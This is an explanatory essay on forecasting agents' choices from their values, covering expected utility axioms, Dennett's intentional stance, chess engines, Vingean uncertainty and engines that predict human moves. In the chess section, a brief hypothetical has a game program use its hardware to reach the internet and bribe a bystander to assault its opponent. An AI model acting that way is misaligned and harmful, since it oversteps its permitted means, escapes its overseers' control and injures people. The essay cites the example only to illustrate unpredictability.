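# Predicting agents from their values: when expected utility theory works and where it fails

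## What does it mean to predict an agent from its values?

To predict an agent from its values is to work out what it wants and believes, and from that what it will do. An agent here is anything whose behaviour someone tries to forecast by ascribing aims to it, such as a person, an animal or a program. Expected utility theory, a mathematical account of choice under uncertainty, ranks an agent's options by how much the agent wants each possible outcome and how likely it thinks each outcome is. Daniel Bernoulli proposed an early version in 1738, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it from axioms in 1944, and Leonard Savage extended it in 1954 to cases where the agent isn't given the probabilities.

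People constantly predict what others will do from their values, without any theory. Suppose a colleague wants to be home by six and can take one of two trains. The 4.50 is dependable, but to catch it she has to walk out of a meeting. The 5.20 lets her stay to the end, but one day in five it breaks down and she gets home at half past six. Anyone in the office could guess which train she will take, and the guess would draw on her values, her beliefs and her decision machinery. Her values are that she wants to be home by six and would rather not leave the meeting. Her beliefs are about the timetable and how often the 5.20 fails. Her decision machinery is whatever turns these values and beliefs into a choice of train, whether careful calculation, habit or a rule of thumb. Forecasters overlook this part most easily because they usually supply it themselves without noticing.

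To predict what an agent will do from her values, we also have to use her own beliefs, even when they are false. A traveler who relies on an old timetable will turn up for a train that no longer runs, so a good forecast has to account for her mistake.

### Putting numbers on the forecast

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes:

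$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

$A$ is an option, $o$ runs over the outcomes, $U(o)$ is a number that is higher for outcomes the agent prefers, and $P_A(o)$ is the probability of $o$ if the agent takes $A$. (Decision theorists disagree about how to read that "if" when the choice is itself evidence about the state of the world. Her choice of train is no evidence about the signals on the line, so the rival readings agree about her.)

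Here are two utility functions for the colleague, one for an ordinary Tuesday and one for her daughter's birthday.

| Outcome | Ordinary day | Birthday |
|---|---|---|
| Home by six, meeting finished | 10 | 10 |
| Home by six, meeting cut short | 7 | 9 |
| Home late | 0 | 0 |

On the ordinary day, the 4.50 train is worth 7 for certain and the 5.20 is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so we predict she will take the 5.20. On the birthday, the trains and her beliefs about them are the same, but the 4.50 is worth 9 and the 5.20 is still worth 8, so we predict she will take the 4.50.

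Her ranking of the outcomes is also the same. Only the gaps in utility between them have changed, so a forecaster who knows only the order of her preferences can't make this forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the same reversal with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. If the utilities are 10 for walking dry and unencumbered, 5 for dry with an umbrella and 0 for wet, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 to 4. If they are 8, 4 and 2 in the same order, leaving it at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4.

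Utilities are also not amounts of money. Bernoulli's example was a lottery ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and gives an even chance of 20,000 or nothing. The average payout is 10,000, so anyone who valued every ducat equally would buy it. Bernoulli thought that a rich man would be sensible to buy the ticket and a pauper would not, because each further ducat matters less to someone who already has many. A forecaster who treats utility as money will wrongly predict that the pauper buys the ticket.

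### Where the numbers come from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains what a number like the 7 in the table means, using a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and then to von Neumann and Morgenstern. We set the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 10. We then offer the agent a choice between the middle outcome for certain and a lottery between the best and the worst, and vary the odds until she has no preference. If that happens when the lottery gives a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome, the middle one has a utility of 7. The 5.20 train is a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of the best outcome, so she takes it. On the birthday she would have needed a 90 per cent chance.

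This takes for granted that she judges lotteries by their expected utility in the first place. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem replaces that assumption with four conditions, or axioms, on her preferences:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A. Someone whose preferences ran in a circle could pay for a round of trades and finish with what she started with, minus the money.
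- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C may be. The same holds at odds other than fifty-fifty.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions exactly when there is a utility function on outcomes such that the agent always ranks lotteries by expected utility. Only the scale and zero point of this function are arbitrary. Doubling all the colleague's utilities and adding 20 turns 0, 7 and 10 into 20, 34 and 40 but changes no forecast. The utilities therefore have no absolute size, and it is meaningless to ask whether her 7 is bigger than another commuter's 7.

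If the axioms hold, a predictor who knows how the colleague ranks the three outcomes needs only the 70 per cent figure to predict every choice she would make between lotteries over them. There are infinitely many such lotteries, and the predictions include choices she has never faced.

People may not satisfy the axioms. Continuity seems doubtful to those who say they would not risk death for ten dollars at any odds, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most of them would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, despite the small risk of being killed. The more serious worry is independence, which people violate in well-known experiments.

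### Getting beliefs out of choices

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries come with known probabilities, but choices about trains don't. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) framed the problem so that an agent's choices would reveal her beliefs as well as her values. He distinguished states of the world from consequences, which are anything that may happen to the agent. Her beliefs are about the states, which she is uncertain of, and her desires are about the consequences. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. In his example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. With two possible states of the egg and three acts, there are six consequences, ranging from a six-egg omelet to no omelet and five good eggs wasted.

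We can then infer the colleague's beliefs from her bets. Suppose she can choose between winning a bottle of wine if the 5.20 runs on time and winning the same bottle if a fair die shows five or less. If she picks the die, she thinks the train is less than five-sixths likely to be on time. If she would rather bet on the train than on the die showing four or less, she thinks the train is more than two-thirds likely to be on time. Savage proved that when someone's preferences over all such acts satisfy his axioms, exactly one probability function, together with a utility function fixed up to scale and zero point, represents her as maximising expected utility. The method assumes that the prize is worth the same to her in every state. If she mainly wants the wine as consolation for a broken-down train, her bets won't accurately reflect her beliefs.

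The independence axiom is a large part of why beliefs and values can be separated so neatly. *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* states the axiom informally as the condition that what an agent prefers in one possible world doesn't depend on what it thinks happens in the others. Each world can have its own utility, to be weighted by probability and added to the rest, only if this condition holds. Suppose a coin flip determines which fruit someone gets, and she wants an apple on heads only if she would also have got an apple on tails. No single utility for "an apple on heads" would predict her choices.

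An apparent counterexample from a commenter on the essay is consistent with independence. People want a Nintendo if they are getting a Nintendo game, and a PlayStation if they are getting a PlayStation game. The console and the game arrive in the same world, so "console with matching game" can be an outcome with a high utility. Independence rules out such dependence only between outcomes that can't both happen.

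Even with independence in place, the mathematics alone isn't enough to separate beliefs from values. The essay credits Vladimir Nesov with observing that two probability functions can represent the same preferences as a probability function and a utility function, and that one can mix the two until neither is clearly the "beliefs". In Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory, the permitted rescalings also change probabilities and utilities together. Savage gets a unique answer by assuming that a consequence has the same value in every state.

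Separating probabilities from utilities helps a predictor when news arrives. Suppose that at four o'clock the colleague hears of a signal fault that makes the 5.20 an even bet. The forecaster lowers one probability, leaves the colleague's utilities unchanged and recomputes. The 5.20 now has an expected utility of 5, against 7 for leaving early, so the forecaster predicts that she will leave early.

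### Advice, description and prediction

Expected utility theory can be normative, about how people should choose, or descriptive, about how they do choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes a predictive use, in which the theory may misdescribe people's psychology and still get their choices right. Arguments about the theory go wrong when people confuse these uses. The theory fails to predict choices in many real situations, but it can still be good advice.

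We can't conclude that people more or less follow the axioms just because the axioms are good advice. In 1952, Savage and the economist Milton Friedman argued that the axioms' appeal to people on reflection is some reason to suppose that people avoid flagrant violations. Starmer (2004), in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, objects that this argument lacks the premise that people seldom act against principles they endorse. That premise is an empirical claim, and the evidence he reviews goes against it. Savage himself violated the independence axiom when he first encountered a well-known test of it.

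Savage had modest expectations of expected utility theory as a way to predict behaviour. In a passage that Starmer quotes, he allowed that people could read it as a "crude and shallow empirical theory" that works in suitably limited domains, and he added that everybody uses parts of it to predict other people. In a memorandum in *Psychological Probabilities*, he said more bluntly that the theory has to be tested by experiment in each context, and that its psychological assumptions are naive enough that we should expect it to fail in many contexts.

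The standard defence of using expected utility theory to predict people's behaviour is that the theory is not meant to describe how they think. In 1948, Friedman and Savage anticipated the objection that nobody consults a utility curve before buying insurance. They replied that the hypothesis is only that people behave "as if they calculated and compared expected utilities", and that the only test of it is whether its predictions are accurate.

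Their example was an expert billiard player. One could predict his shots very well by supposing that he knows the formulas for the paths of the balls, judges the angles exactly by eye and calculates instantly. He doesn't actually do this, and if asked how he picks a shot, he may say that he just figures it out. The prediction works because he wouldn't be an expert unless he could reach roughly the same results by some means.

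The as-if argument is a good one for billiard players because they became experts through years of practice in a game where bad shots visibly lose. Friedman made a parallel case for firms in 1953, arguing that competition tends to remove those that stray far from maximum profit, however their managers actually set prices. Starmer grants that markets might discipline individual choices under risk in a similar way, but finds little direct evidence that they do. No similar process removes commuters who catch the wrong train. The as-if defence therefore justifies trying the model on the colleague, but gives hardly any reason to expect it to succeed.

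*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that the principle of maximising expected utility specifies which act an agent chooses, not how the agent arrives at it. The common objection that nobody has time to work out expected utilities all day therefore fails. If calculation takes time and effort, then stopping to calculate will usually have a lower expected utility than just doing one of the things under consideration. Habits, plans and rules of thumb can maximise expected utility with little effort, so someone who brushes her teeth every morning without thinking may be doing exactly what the principle recommends.

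Nobody can follow the principle in full. Savage wrote that it is beyond human power even to plan a picnic or play a game of chess by surveying every possible policy in every possible state. People cut the problem down to what he called a small world, with a handful of states and acts, and he admitted that he could give no sharp rules for choosing one. The predictor has the same difficulty, since he has to guess which small world the target is using. The table above has two trains and no bus. If the bus would suit the colleague best but she has never thought of it, a forecaster who adds it to the table will predict her choice less accurately.

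### The procedure, step by step

With the pieces in place, prediction from values comes down to this:

1. Ascribe values to the target, as a utility function over outcomes.
2. Ascribe beliefs, as probabilities or at least as a list of what the target thinks possible.
3. Choose the decision machinery that will turn them into a choice.
4. Run that machinery on the ascribed values and beliefs.
5. Read off the choice. That is the forecast.

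The computer scientists Brafman and Tennenholtz formalised this kind of prediction in *Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model*, with a robot as the target. The robot has to find a small can, which is at A, B or C, and it can recognise the can from two metres away. Its utility falls by one for every metre it travels. The plan "go to A, and if the can isn't there go on to B" has a utility of 19 if the can is at A and 15 if it is at B.

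An observer knows this utility function and assumes the robot uses maximin, a decision criterion that picks the plan whose worst case is best. He then watches the robot set off on a path that leans towards A and B. The robot would have headed straight for a single location if it had believed the can was there, and would have kept nearer the middle if it had thought all three locations possible. So the observer ascribes to it the belief that the can is at A or B, and predicts that it will carry on until it can see which. If the robot then sees the can at B, the observer updates the ascribed belief to B alone and predicts a turn towards B.

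The robot may contain nothing that resembles a belief. Brafman and Tennenholtz need only assume that some set of beliefs and utilities fits what it has done so far, and that those beliefs change in an orderly way. In their version, the robot continues to consider the same things possible, except those it has since seen to be false.

A forecaster could instead trace the robot's program or the colleague's nervous system forward from its present state. A complete mechanical model would predict better than any other method, but observers often lack the information to build one. They can build a model of beliefs and goals from visible behaviour and some background knowledge. Brafman and Tennenholtz add that a model of beliefs and goals can be worth using even when the program's source code is available, because it may be more intuitive or take less computing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls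 this way of predicting the intentional stance. Its advantage over mechanical prediction shrinks as the target gets simpler. A thermostat can do so few things that an engineer can predict its behaviour from its wiring.

The other rival method is to predict from past frequency. If the colleague took the 5.20 on forty of the last fifty working days, a forecaster can put the chance that she takes it today at 80 per cent without considering what she wants. This is hard to beat as long as nothing changes, and a forecaster with a long record and a stable timetable should probably use it. But the count can't be used to predict what she will do when the railway adds a 5.05, or on the birthday if the fifty days didn't include one. Prediction from values gives an answer in both cases because it considers what the new situation is worth to her. Whether that answer is right depends on all three of the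 forecaster's inputs.

The method used to get from an agent's values to a choice can determine the prediction. On the ordinary day, with the same utilities and the same one-in-five chance of a breakdown, an expected utility maximiser takes the 5.20, because its expected utility is 8 and that of the 4.50 is 7. Maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case, selects the 4.50, because its worst case is 7 and that of the 5.20 is 0. Most everyday forecasters use neither rule. They imagine wanting what the colleague wants and notice what they feel inclined to do. Their prediction then depends on their own caution or carelessness, so a nervous traveller will predict that she takes the 4.50 without having learned anything about her.

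Predicting someone by imagining yourself in their place sometimes works much better than treating them as an ideal maximiser. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* imagines offering someone £100 for the prime factors of 82,717, with ten seconds to answer. She wants the money, and the answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic she already accepts. An ideal maximiser, who by definition believes everything that follows from its beliefs, would collect the £100. A predictor who tries the problem himself fails to solve it in time, forecasts that she will too, and is almost certainly right. Chess is another example. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either one side has a winning strategy from the first move or both can force a draw, so two ideal maximisers who cared only about winning would agree a draw at once, or one would resign immediately.

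## Why does knowing what a chess engine wants help to predict it?

Real chess programs can't play like Zermelo's ideal maximisers, because none of them can search the game to its end. A program's opponent has to guess its next move. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) compared the intentional stance with two other ways of making that guess, the physical stance and the design stance.

Taking the physical stance means predicting what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle someone could trace the currents through the computer until it printed its move, but there are far too many variables. People mostly take this stance when a computer is broken, for example when it won't respond because it isn't plugged in. Taking the design stance means predicting what the machine will do from how it is meant to function, assuming that every part works. A programmer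 could follow the program's instructions by hand and arrive at the same move. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to do this.

The player can still take the intentional stance. She works out which move would be most rational, given the aim of winning, the rules, and the information the machine has, and expects the machine to make it. Like the design stance, this assumes that the program works as its designers intended. It also assumes that the design is good enough to find the best move, but she can ignore how the program works.

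Dennett treats the choice of stance as a practical one. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing it. As with the robot looking for its can, the machine doesn't need to really have beliefs and desires for the intentional stance to work. A forecaster who prefers to talk about stored information and goal settings will make the same prediction.

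He also called these forecasts "very precarious". They can fail if the player is wrong about the machine's goals or information, if several moves are equally good, if she can't find the best move herself, or if the program has a design weakness. The machine's information includes any data it has on her. If it has a record of her failing to see four moves ahead, its best move may be a trap that would be pointless against a stronger opponent.

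### Ruling moves out

Dennett (1981) made a more modest claim in *True Believers*, that the method lets a player narrow down the computer's moves even when she can't predict the exact one. A typical position has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering, so she can rule out the rest.

We can measure how much this helps. A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average. If the player thinks them all equally likely, her uncertainty is $\log_2 35$, or about 5.1 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If she can narrow them down to four equally likely moves, only $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits are left. Dennett's half a dozen would leave about 2.6. She might be wrong to rule out the other 31 moves, but if she allows a 10 per cent chance that the engine will play one of them, she still has only about 2.8 bits left, compared with 5.1 at the start.

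Knowing what the engine wants helps her more when she plans further ahead. If the engine has 35 options on each move, there are about 52.5 million possible sequences for its next five moves, for any given replies of her own. If she can narrow each move to four options, there are 1,024.

Here is a position simple enough to work through in full. The engine is White, with its king on f2 and a pawn on c7, one step from promotion. Black has only a king, which is on b6, next to the pawn. It is White's turn.

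| Engine's legal moves | What happens next | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight king moves | Black's king takes the pawn | Draw |
| Promote to a bishop or a knight | White has too little material to checkmate | Draw |
| Promote to a queen or a rook | White can force checkmate | Win |

Someone who knows only the rules has twelve possible moves to consider, or 3.6 bits of uncertainty. If she assumes that the engine prefers a win to a draw and can see this far ahead, she can rule out ten of them, which leaves two moves, or one bit. If she thought the engine was trying to draw, she would expect one of those ten moves instead.

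We can't predict whether the engine will choose the queen or the rook just from its aim of winning, since both win by force. Almost any engine will choose the queen. To predict this, we also need to know that engines usually score a quicker checkmate more highly, and that a queen gives checkmate sooner.

A forecaster deserves little credit for predicting a move that is clearly better than the alternatives. *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine*, which uses engine scores to predict human moves, treats a match on such a move as much less significant than a match when many moves are nearly equal.

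### Predicting a stronger player

In most positions the player can't check every line to the end. She predicts the move that looks best to her, but a stronger engine has often found a better one. According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, such wrong predictions are unavoidable. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves, so a weaker player can't predict them all.

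When we consider an agent more capable than we are, we become less sure what it will do but more sure how things will turn out. This is called Vingean uncertainty, after Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, rejected it and told him that nobody else could write it either.

You can be very unsure of a chess engine's moves and still be confident of the result. In a thought experiment from Arbital, you play Deep Blue and write down a probability for every legal move before each of its turns. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using the probabilities you would write down for Deep Blue. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

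Suppose that on each turn you give moves that look like blunders a combined probability of 5 per cent. RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using your probabilities, has an 87 per cent chance of playing at least one of them over forty moves, and it will probably be a real blunder. Deep Blue may also play a move that you thought was a blunder, but only if it rates that move above every other. It has then probably found something you missed, so you should expect the rest of the game to go worse than you thought, whereas a surprise from RandomBlue should make you expect to win sooner.

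With unlimited computing power, you could follow your probabilities for each move through every possible game and derive your forecast of the result from them. Nobody can do this, so your belief that Deep Blue is a strong player contains information that your guesses about single moves don't.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents unpredictability as a formal impossibility result. For chess engines, I would make the narrower claim that a weaker player can't match the engine's choices by her own reasoning. She may be able to predict most of its moves by running a copy of it, but then she can also play about as well as it does, so the argument still holds. It doesn't apply to very simple games, where there may be no better play to find. In the pawn ending above, for example, a beginner who knows how promotion works can predict what the strongest engine will play.

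### Predicting the result

A person can expect different results from two chess players even when she predicts the same moves for both. In an example from *Belief in Intelligence*, a weak player believes that Kasparov is better than Mr G, an ordinary grandmaster. She can only predict that either man will play the move that looks best to her, so her move forecasts for the two are identical. Her belief that Kasparov is better affects only her forecast of who will win.

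The same essay compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that he will reach the airport, and he would be just as confident if they had started from a different house. To make that prediction, he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently enough and knows the city well enough.

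A predictor needs to know what an agent is trying to achieve, what it knows and which actions it can take to forecast its moves, and she must be nearly as good as the agent at finding the best one. She doesn't need that skill to forecast the outcome, but she does have to judge, usually from the agent's record, whether it is good enough to get what it wants despite the obstacles. She can't judge this from the agent's values alone. Both players in a chess game want to win, for example, so knowing what they want doesn't help her predict which one will.

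One reader of the essay objected that we can also predict that a pinball will end up in the hole without being able to plot its path, and we don't call gravity intelligent because of that. I think another reader gave the right answer. If you know the odds of every bounce, you can work out that the ball will reach the bottom. But the odds a weak player gives to each of Kasparov's moves don't imply that he will win, so to predict that, she also has to know that he is trying to win.

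A forecast of the result is useful to someone betting on the game, but a player deciding where to put her bishop needs to predict the computer's moves. Her prediction needn't be exact. Dennett points out that we can't predict a stock trader's exact purchases, but may be very confident that he won't buy utilities today. Similarly, if taking the player's knight would lose the computer a rook a few moves later, she may be confident that it won't take the knight, even if she has no idea what it will do instead.

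### Using one engine to predict another

If the player's own chess isn't good enough to predict an engine, she can use a different engine to do it. Gundawar, Li and Bertsekas (2024), in *Superior Computer Chess with Model Predictive Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Rollout*, built a chess program on this idea. The program lists all its legal moves. For each one, it runs an engine that stands in for the opponent and finds a reply. It then uses an engine to score the position after that reply, and plays the move that leads to the best score:

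$$u^* = \arg\max_{u} E\big(f(x,u,\nu(x,u))\big)$$

Here $x$ is the current position, $u$ is a legal move, $\nu(x,u)$ is the predicted reply, $f$ gives the position after both moves, and $E$ is the score, where higher numbers are better for the program (the original uses the opposite sign). The stand-in is the decision machinery in this forecast. It doesn't have to be given the opponent's goal, because every chess engine is built to win.

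The program played matches against Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, which also served as the stand-in and the scorer. In one version, the stand-in predicted the opponent's replies exactly. In another, the stand-in was a separate copy with the same time limit, and it sometimes chose a different move from the real opponent. A simpler version predicted no reply and only scored, from the opponent's point of view, the position after each legal move.

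| Stockfish's time limit | Exact prediction | Separate copy as stand-in | No predicted reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 7.5–2.5 | 8–2 | 6.5–3.5 |
| 2 seconds | 5–5 | 5.5–4.5 | 5–5 |
| 5 seconds | 5–5 | 10–10 | – |

The program didn't lose a game in either version with a stand-in, so 8–2 means six wins and four draws. That is a real gain, but most of it disappears at two seconds, where 5.5–4.5 means a single win in ten games. At five seconds Stockfish plays almost perfectly, so there is little left to improve. When Komodo Dragon, a weaker engine, filled all the roles, the program still won 6–4 at five seconds with a separate copy as the stand-in.

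Predicting the opponent's reply probably helps the program, but ten-game matches are too short to show by how much. At half a second, the full program beats an even score by 3 points, and the version that doesn't predict a reply beats it by 1.5. Gundawar and colleagues suspect that considering every legal move on the first step is a large part of the explanation. The program also does far more computing than its opponent. With 35 legal moves, it needs about 35 predicted replies and 35 scores, or around 70 times the work of a single evaluation, while the opponent got only the resources that the program used to evaluate one legal move. Running the calculations in parallel cuts the waiting time to about twice that of a single evaluation, but doesn't reduce the work.

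The stand-in also has to be strong. If it misses a move that captures the program's queen, the program may leave its queen to be taken. Gundawar and colleagues conclude that the stand-in should play at least as well as the real opponent. For an unknown opponent they recommend any competent engine, but in every match they report with a stand-in, the stand-in was the same kind of engine as the opponent and had the same time limit. The matches therefore don't show how well the method works against a player whose style is unknown.

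Even with a strong stand-in, the program made rare mistakes, apparently because it prepares for one reply when the opponent may have a better one. Gundawar and colleagues added a safeguard that makes the program play the scoring engine's preferred move whenever the engine rates it above the program's own choice. With a separate copy of Stockfish as the stand-in, the safeguard raised the score at two seconds from 5.5–4.5 to 6.5–3.5, but lowered it at half a second from 8–2 to 7–3. Differences this small could easily be luck.

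### Why chess suits this kind of prediction

Predicting the colleague's train in the last section meant guessing how much she minded leaving a meeting early. A chess player already knows the goal of the engine she is playing, because the rules rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. Whatever is good for the engine is bad for her, so she can judge its options by which would hurt her most, as the version of the program without a predicted reply does.

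She doesn't have to guess much about its beliefs either. Both sides can see the whole position, and there are no dice or hidden cards. Both can also work out every legal move from the rules, so chess has no equivalent of the bus that the commuter never thought of.

Knowing what the engine wants would not help much if it played badly. The intentional stance assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Dennett says we should expect the stance to work when we have reason to believe this and the other stances are impractical. We have good reason to believe it of chess engines, because their designers have spent decades finding and removing losing moves. Dennett thought that natural selection gives us a similar but looser reason to expect animals to do what suits their needs. Philosophers have questioned whether assuming rationality works as well for people.

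Chess also makes it easier to tell why a forecast failed. When a person does something unexpected, we tend to suppose that he didn't hear, or wanted something else, before we decide that he was irrational. We can explain almost anything he does by revising the beliefs and values we attribute to him. An engine's goal and the position on the board are fixed, so if it doesn't make the predicted move, either the engine or the forecaster probably misjudged the position.

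### Where the forecast goes wrong

Saying that an engine wants to win is a simplification. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon argued that an exhaustive search could in principle settle whether any position is a win, a loss or a draw, but would take far too long. He proposed looking a few moves ahead and using a scoring function to estimate how good the resulting positions are. The engine works backwards from these scores to choose its move, on the assumption that each side will choose the moves that score best for itself. As Gundawar and colleagues explain, all the major chess programs still work this way, although neural networks now do much of the scoring.

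The scoring function is a proxy for winning. An engine that scored only the final result would have no basis for choosing between opening moves, because its search would almost never reach the end of the game. A simple scoring function might count a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. Having more pieces usually helps a player win, but an engine that uses this function will sometimes take a piece when doing so loses the game.

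Limited search causes mistakes of its own. Suppose an engine searches three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and is about to lose a rook whatever it does. If it plays an ordinary move, the opponent takes the rook on the second move, so the engine scores the line at −5. If it instead gives away a pawn with check, the opponent takes the pawn on the second move, the engine moves again on the third, and the opponent takes the rook on the fourth, which is beyond the engine's search. The engine scores this line at −1, so it gives away the pawn, and then it loses the rook anyway. Chess programmers call this the horizon effect.

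A player who assumes that the engine is trying to win, and will do it well, won't predict that it gives away the pawn. To predict this, she needs to know how far ahead it searches and how it counts pieces, so she has to take the design stance after all. Strong engines make fewer mistakes of this kind because they search much further, and look longer at positions where captures are still going on, but they still make some. At half a second a move, Stockfish lost six games out of ten to the program built around it. Many grandmasters believe that perfect play from both sides leads to a draw. If they are right, Stockfish must have made a losing mistake in each of the six games, and someone who predicted that it would always play the best move would have been wrong at those points.

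Engines also try to win only by moving pieces. A person who badly wanted to win might try to distract or bribe her opponent. We don't expect this of Stockfish, because its search contains only legal chess moves. We couldn't learn that fact about its decision machinery from how it ranks wins, draws and losses.

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives an example about noughts and crosses. Even a perfect program can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, so we can safely predict that it won't win. But suppose the program could use its own transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the person in the face. Its goal would be the same, but we could no longer safely predict that it wouldn't win.

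## What happens when the predictor reasons better or worse than the agent?

A chess player has nearly the same goal as an engine and sees the same board. If we predict that the player will choose the engine's move, we are probably assuming the right values and information. When the prediction fails, the most likely reason is that the player chose a move by a different process. But people also play for other reasons, such as securing a safe draw or enjoying an attack, so some predictions may fail because we assumed the wrong values.

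### Engines as predictors of people

McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, measured how often chess engines choose the same moves as people. They used games from Lichess, a free chess site where each player has a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses. The average rating was 1525, and one player in ten was above 2000. For each 100-point band from 1100 to 1900, they took 10,000 games between players in that band, or about 500,000 positions. They left out each side's first five moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left. They also left out the fastest games, where players often care more about the clock than about the quality of their moves.

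They tested Stockfish at search depths from 1 to 15, counting each side's moves separately. They also tested several versions of Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing against itself. Then they built Maia, which uses the same kind of neural network as Leela but learned from human games. They trained nine versions of Maia, each on 12 million games from one rating band.

| Predictor | Highest share of human moves matched | Rating band where this happened |
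|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, weak version | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, medium version | 40.2% | 1400 |
| Leela, strong version | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia, trained on 1100s | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia, trained on 1500s | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia, trained on 1900s | 52.9% | 1900 |

A stronger chess engine isn't always better at predicting human moves. Stockfish plays better at depth 5 than at depth 1 but matches fewer human moves. Depths 11, 13 and 15 differ a good deal in strength but predict almost equally well. Still, the strongest Stockfish was the best predictor for players of almost every rating, including weak ones, so weakening the engine to a player's level doesn't help.

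For example, suppose a position has six legal moves, and a person plays the best one half of the time and each of the others a tenth of the time. An engine that always plays the best move will match her 50 per cent of the time, but one that plays as well as she does and makes its mistakes independently of hers will match her only 30 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.1 × 0.1). To do better than 50 per cent, a predictor has to identify in advance when she will make a mistake and which move she will play instead.

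Maia's training gave it some of this information. Each version was most accurate at predicting players rated at or slightly above the level it was trained on. Even the least accurate pairing, the 1900 version predicting 1100-rated players, matched 46 per cent of moves, at least as many as any other engine matched at any level. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting large mistakes. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues added a search to Maia, which normally makes an engine stronger, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. The search probably found replies that the players had overlooked.

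Maia learned which moves people choose rather than working them out from the goal of winning, so it doesn't strictly predict from values. If some players like attacking for its own sake, Maia has learned that too. We therefore can't attribute its whole lead over the engines in predicting human moves to a better model of how players reason.

### Predictors since Maia

Maia is no longer the best predictor of human moves. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compared it with later programs on 884,049 positions from Lichess games:

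| Predictor | Human moves matched |
|---|---|
| Maia, using the version closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 (2024) | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Allie (2025), without search | 55.7% |
| Allie (2025), with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 (2026) | 57.1% |

Allie predicted human moves slightly better with search than without it, so looking ahead doesn't always make such predictions worse. Knowing the earlier moves of a game also helps, probably because players form plans and carry them out over several turns. Giving Maia-3 the seven previous positions raised its accuracy substantially, and adding earlier ones made no significant difference.

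Monroe and colleagues used the same network design to improve Leela, which then beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. They trained Maia-3 on human games and Leela on games it had played against itself. The same kind of program can therefore excel at predicting people or at playing chess, depending on whose moves it learns to predict.

Other researchers have tried to predict particular people. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) describes a program that first finds which of a set of known players a new player resembles, then adjusts its predictions to the new player's own moves.

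No predictor could reach 100 per cent, because people don't always play the same move in the same position. Researchers call the highest achievable accuracy the noise ceiling. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* estimates it for a simpler board game by training large networks on human moves. Without such an estimate for chess, we can't tell how much of the remaining 43 per cent a better model could predict.

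### Turning values into probabilities

Another way to improve on the engine's forecast is to keep its values and allow for mistakes. A choice noise model turns the utilities of the options into probabilities of choosing them. The most common one is softmax:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta U(b)}}$$

Here $U(a)$ is the utility of option $a$, the sum runs over all the options, and $\beta$ controls how closely choices follow utility. When $\beta$ is 0, every option is equally likely. As $\beta$ grows, the agent becomes almost certain to choose the best option.

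Suppose a chess player can choose from three moves. Move A keeps the game level, B is worse by a fifth of a pawn, and C loses a whole pawn.

| Move | Utility | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 45.7% | 72.7% |
| B | −0.2 | 37.4% | 26.8% |
| C | −1 | 16.8% | 0.5% |

At $\beta = 5$, for example, the three exponentials are 1, 0.368 and 0.007, which add up to 1.375, so A's share is 1/1.375. The utilities affect the probabilities only through their differences. Doubling all the utilities and halving $\beta$ leaves every probability unchanged, so we can't interpret a value of $\beta$ without knowing the scale of the utilities.

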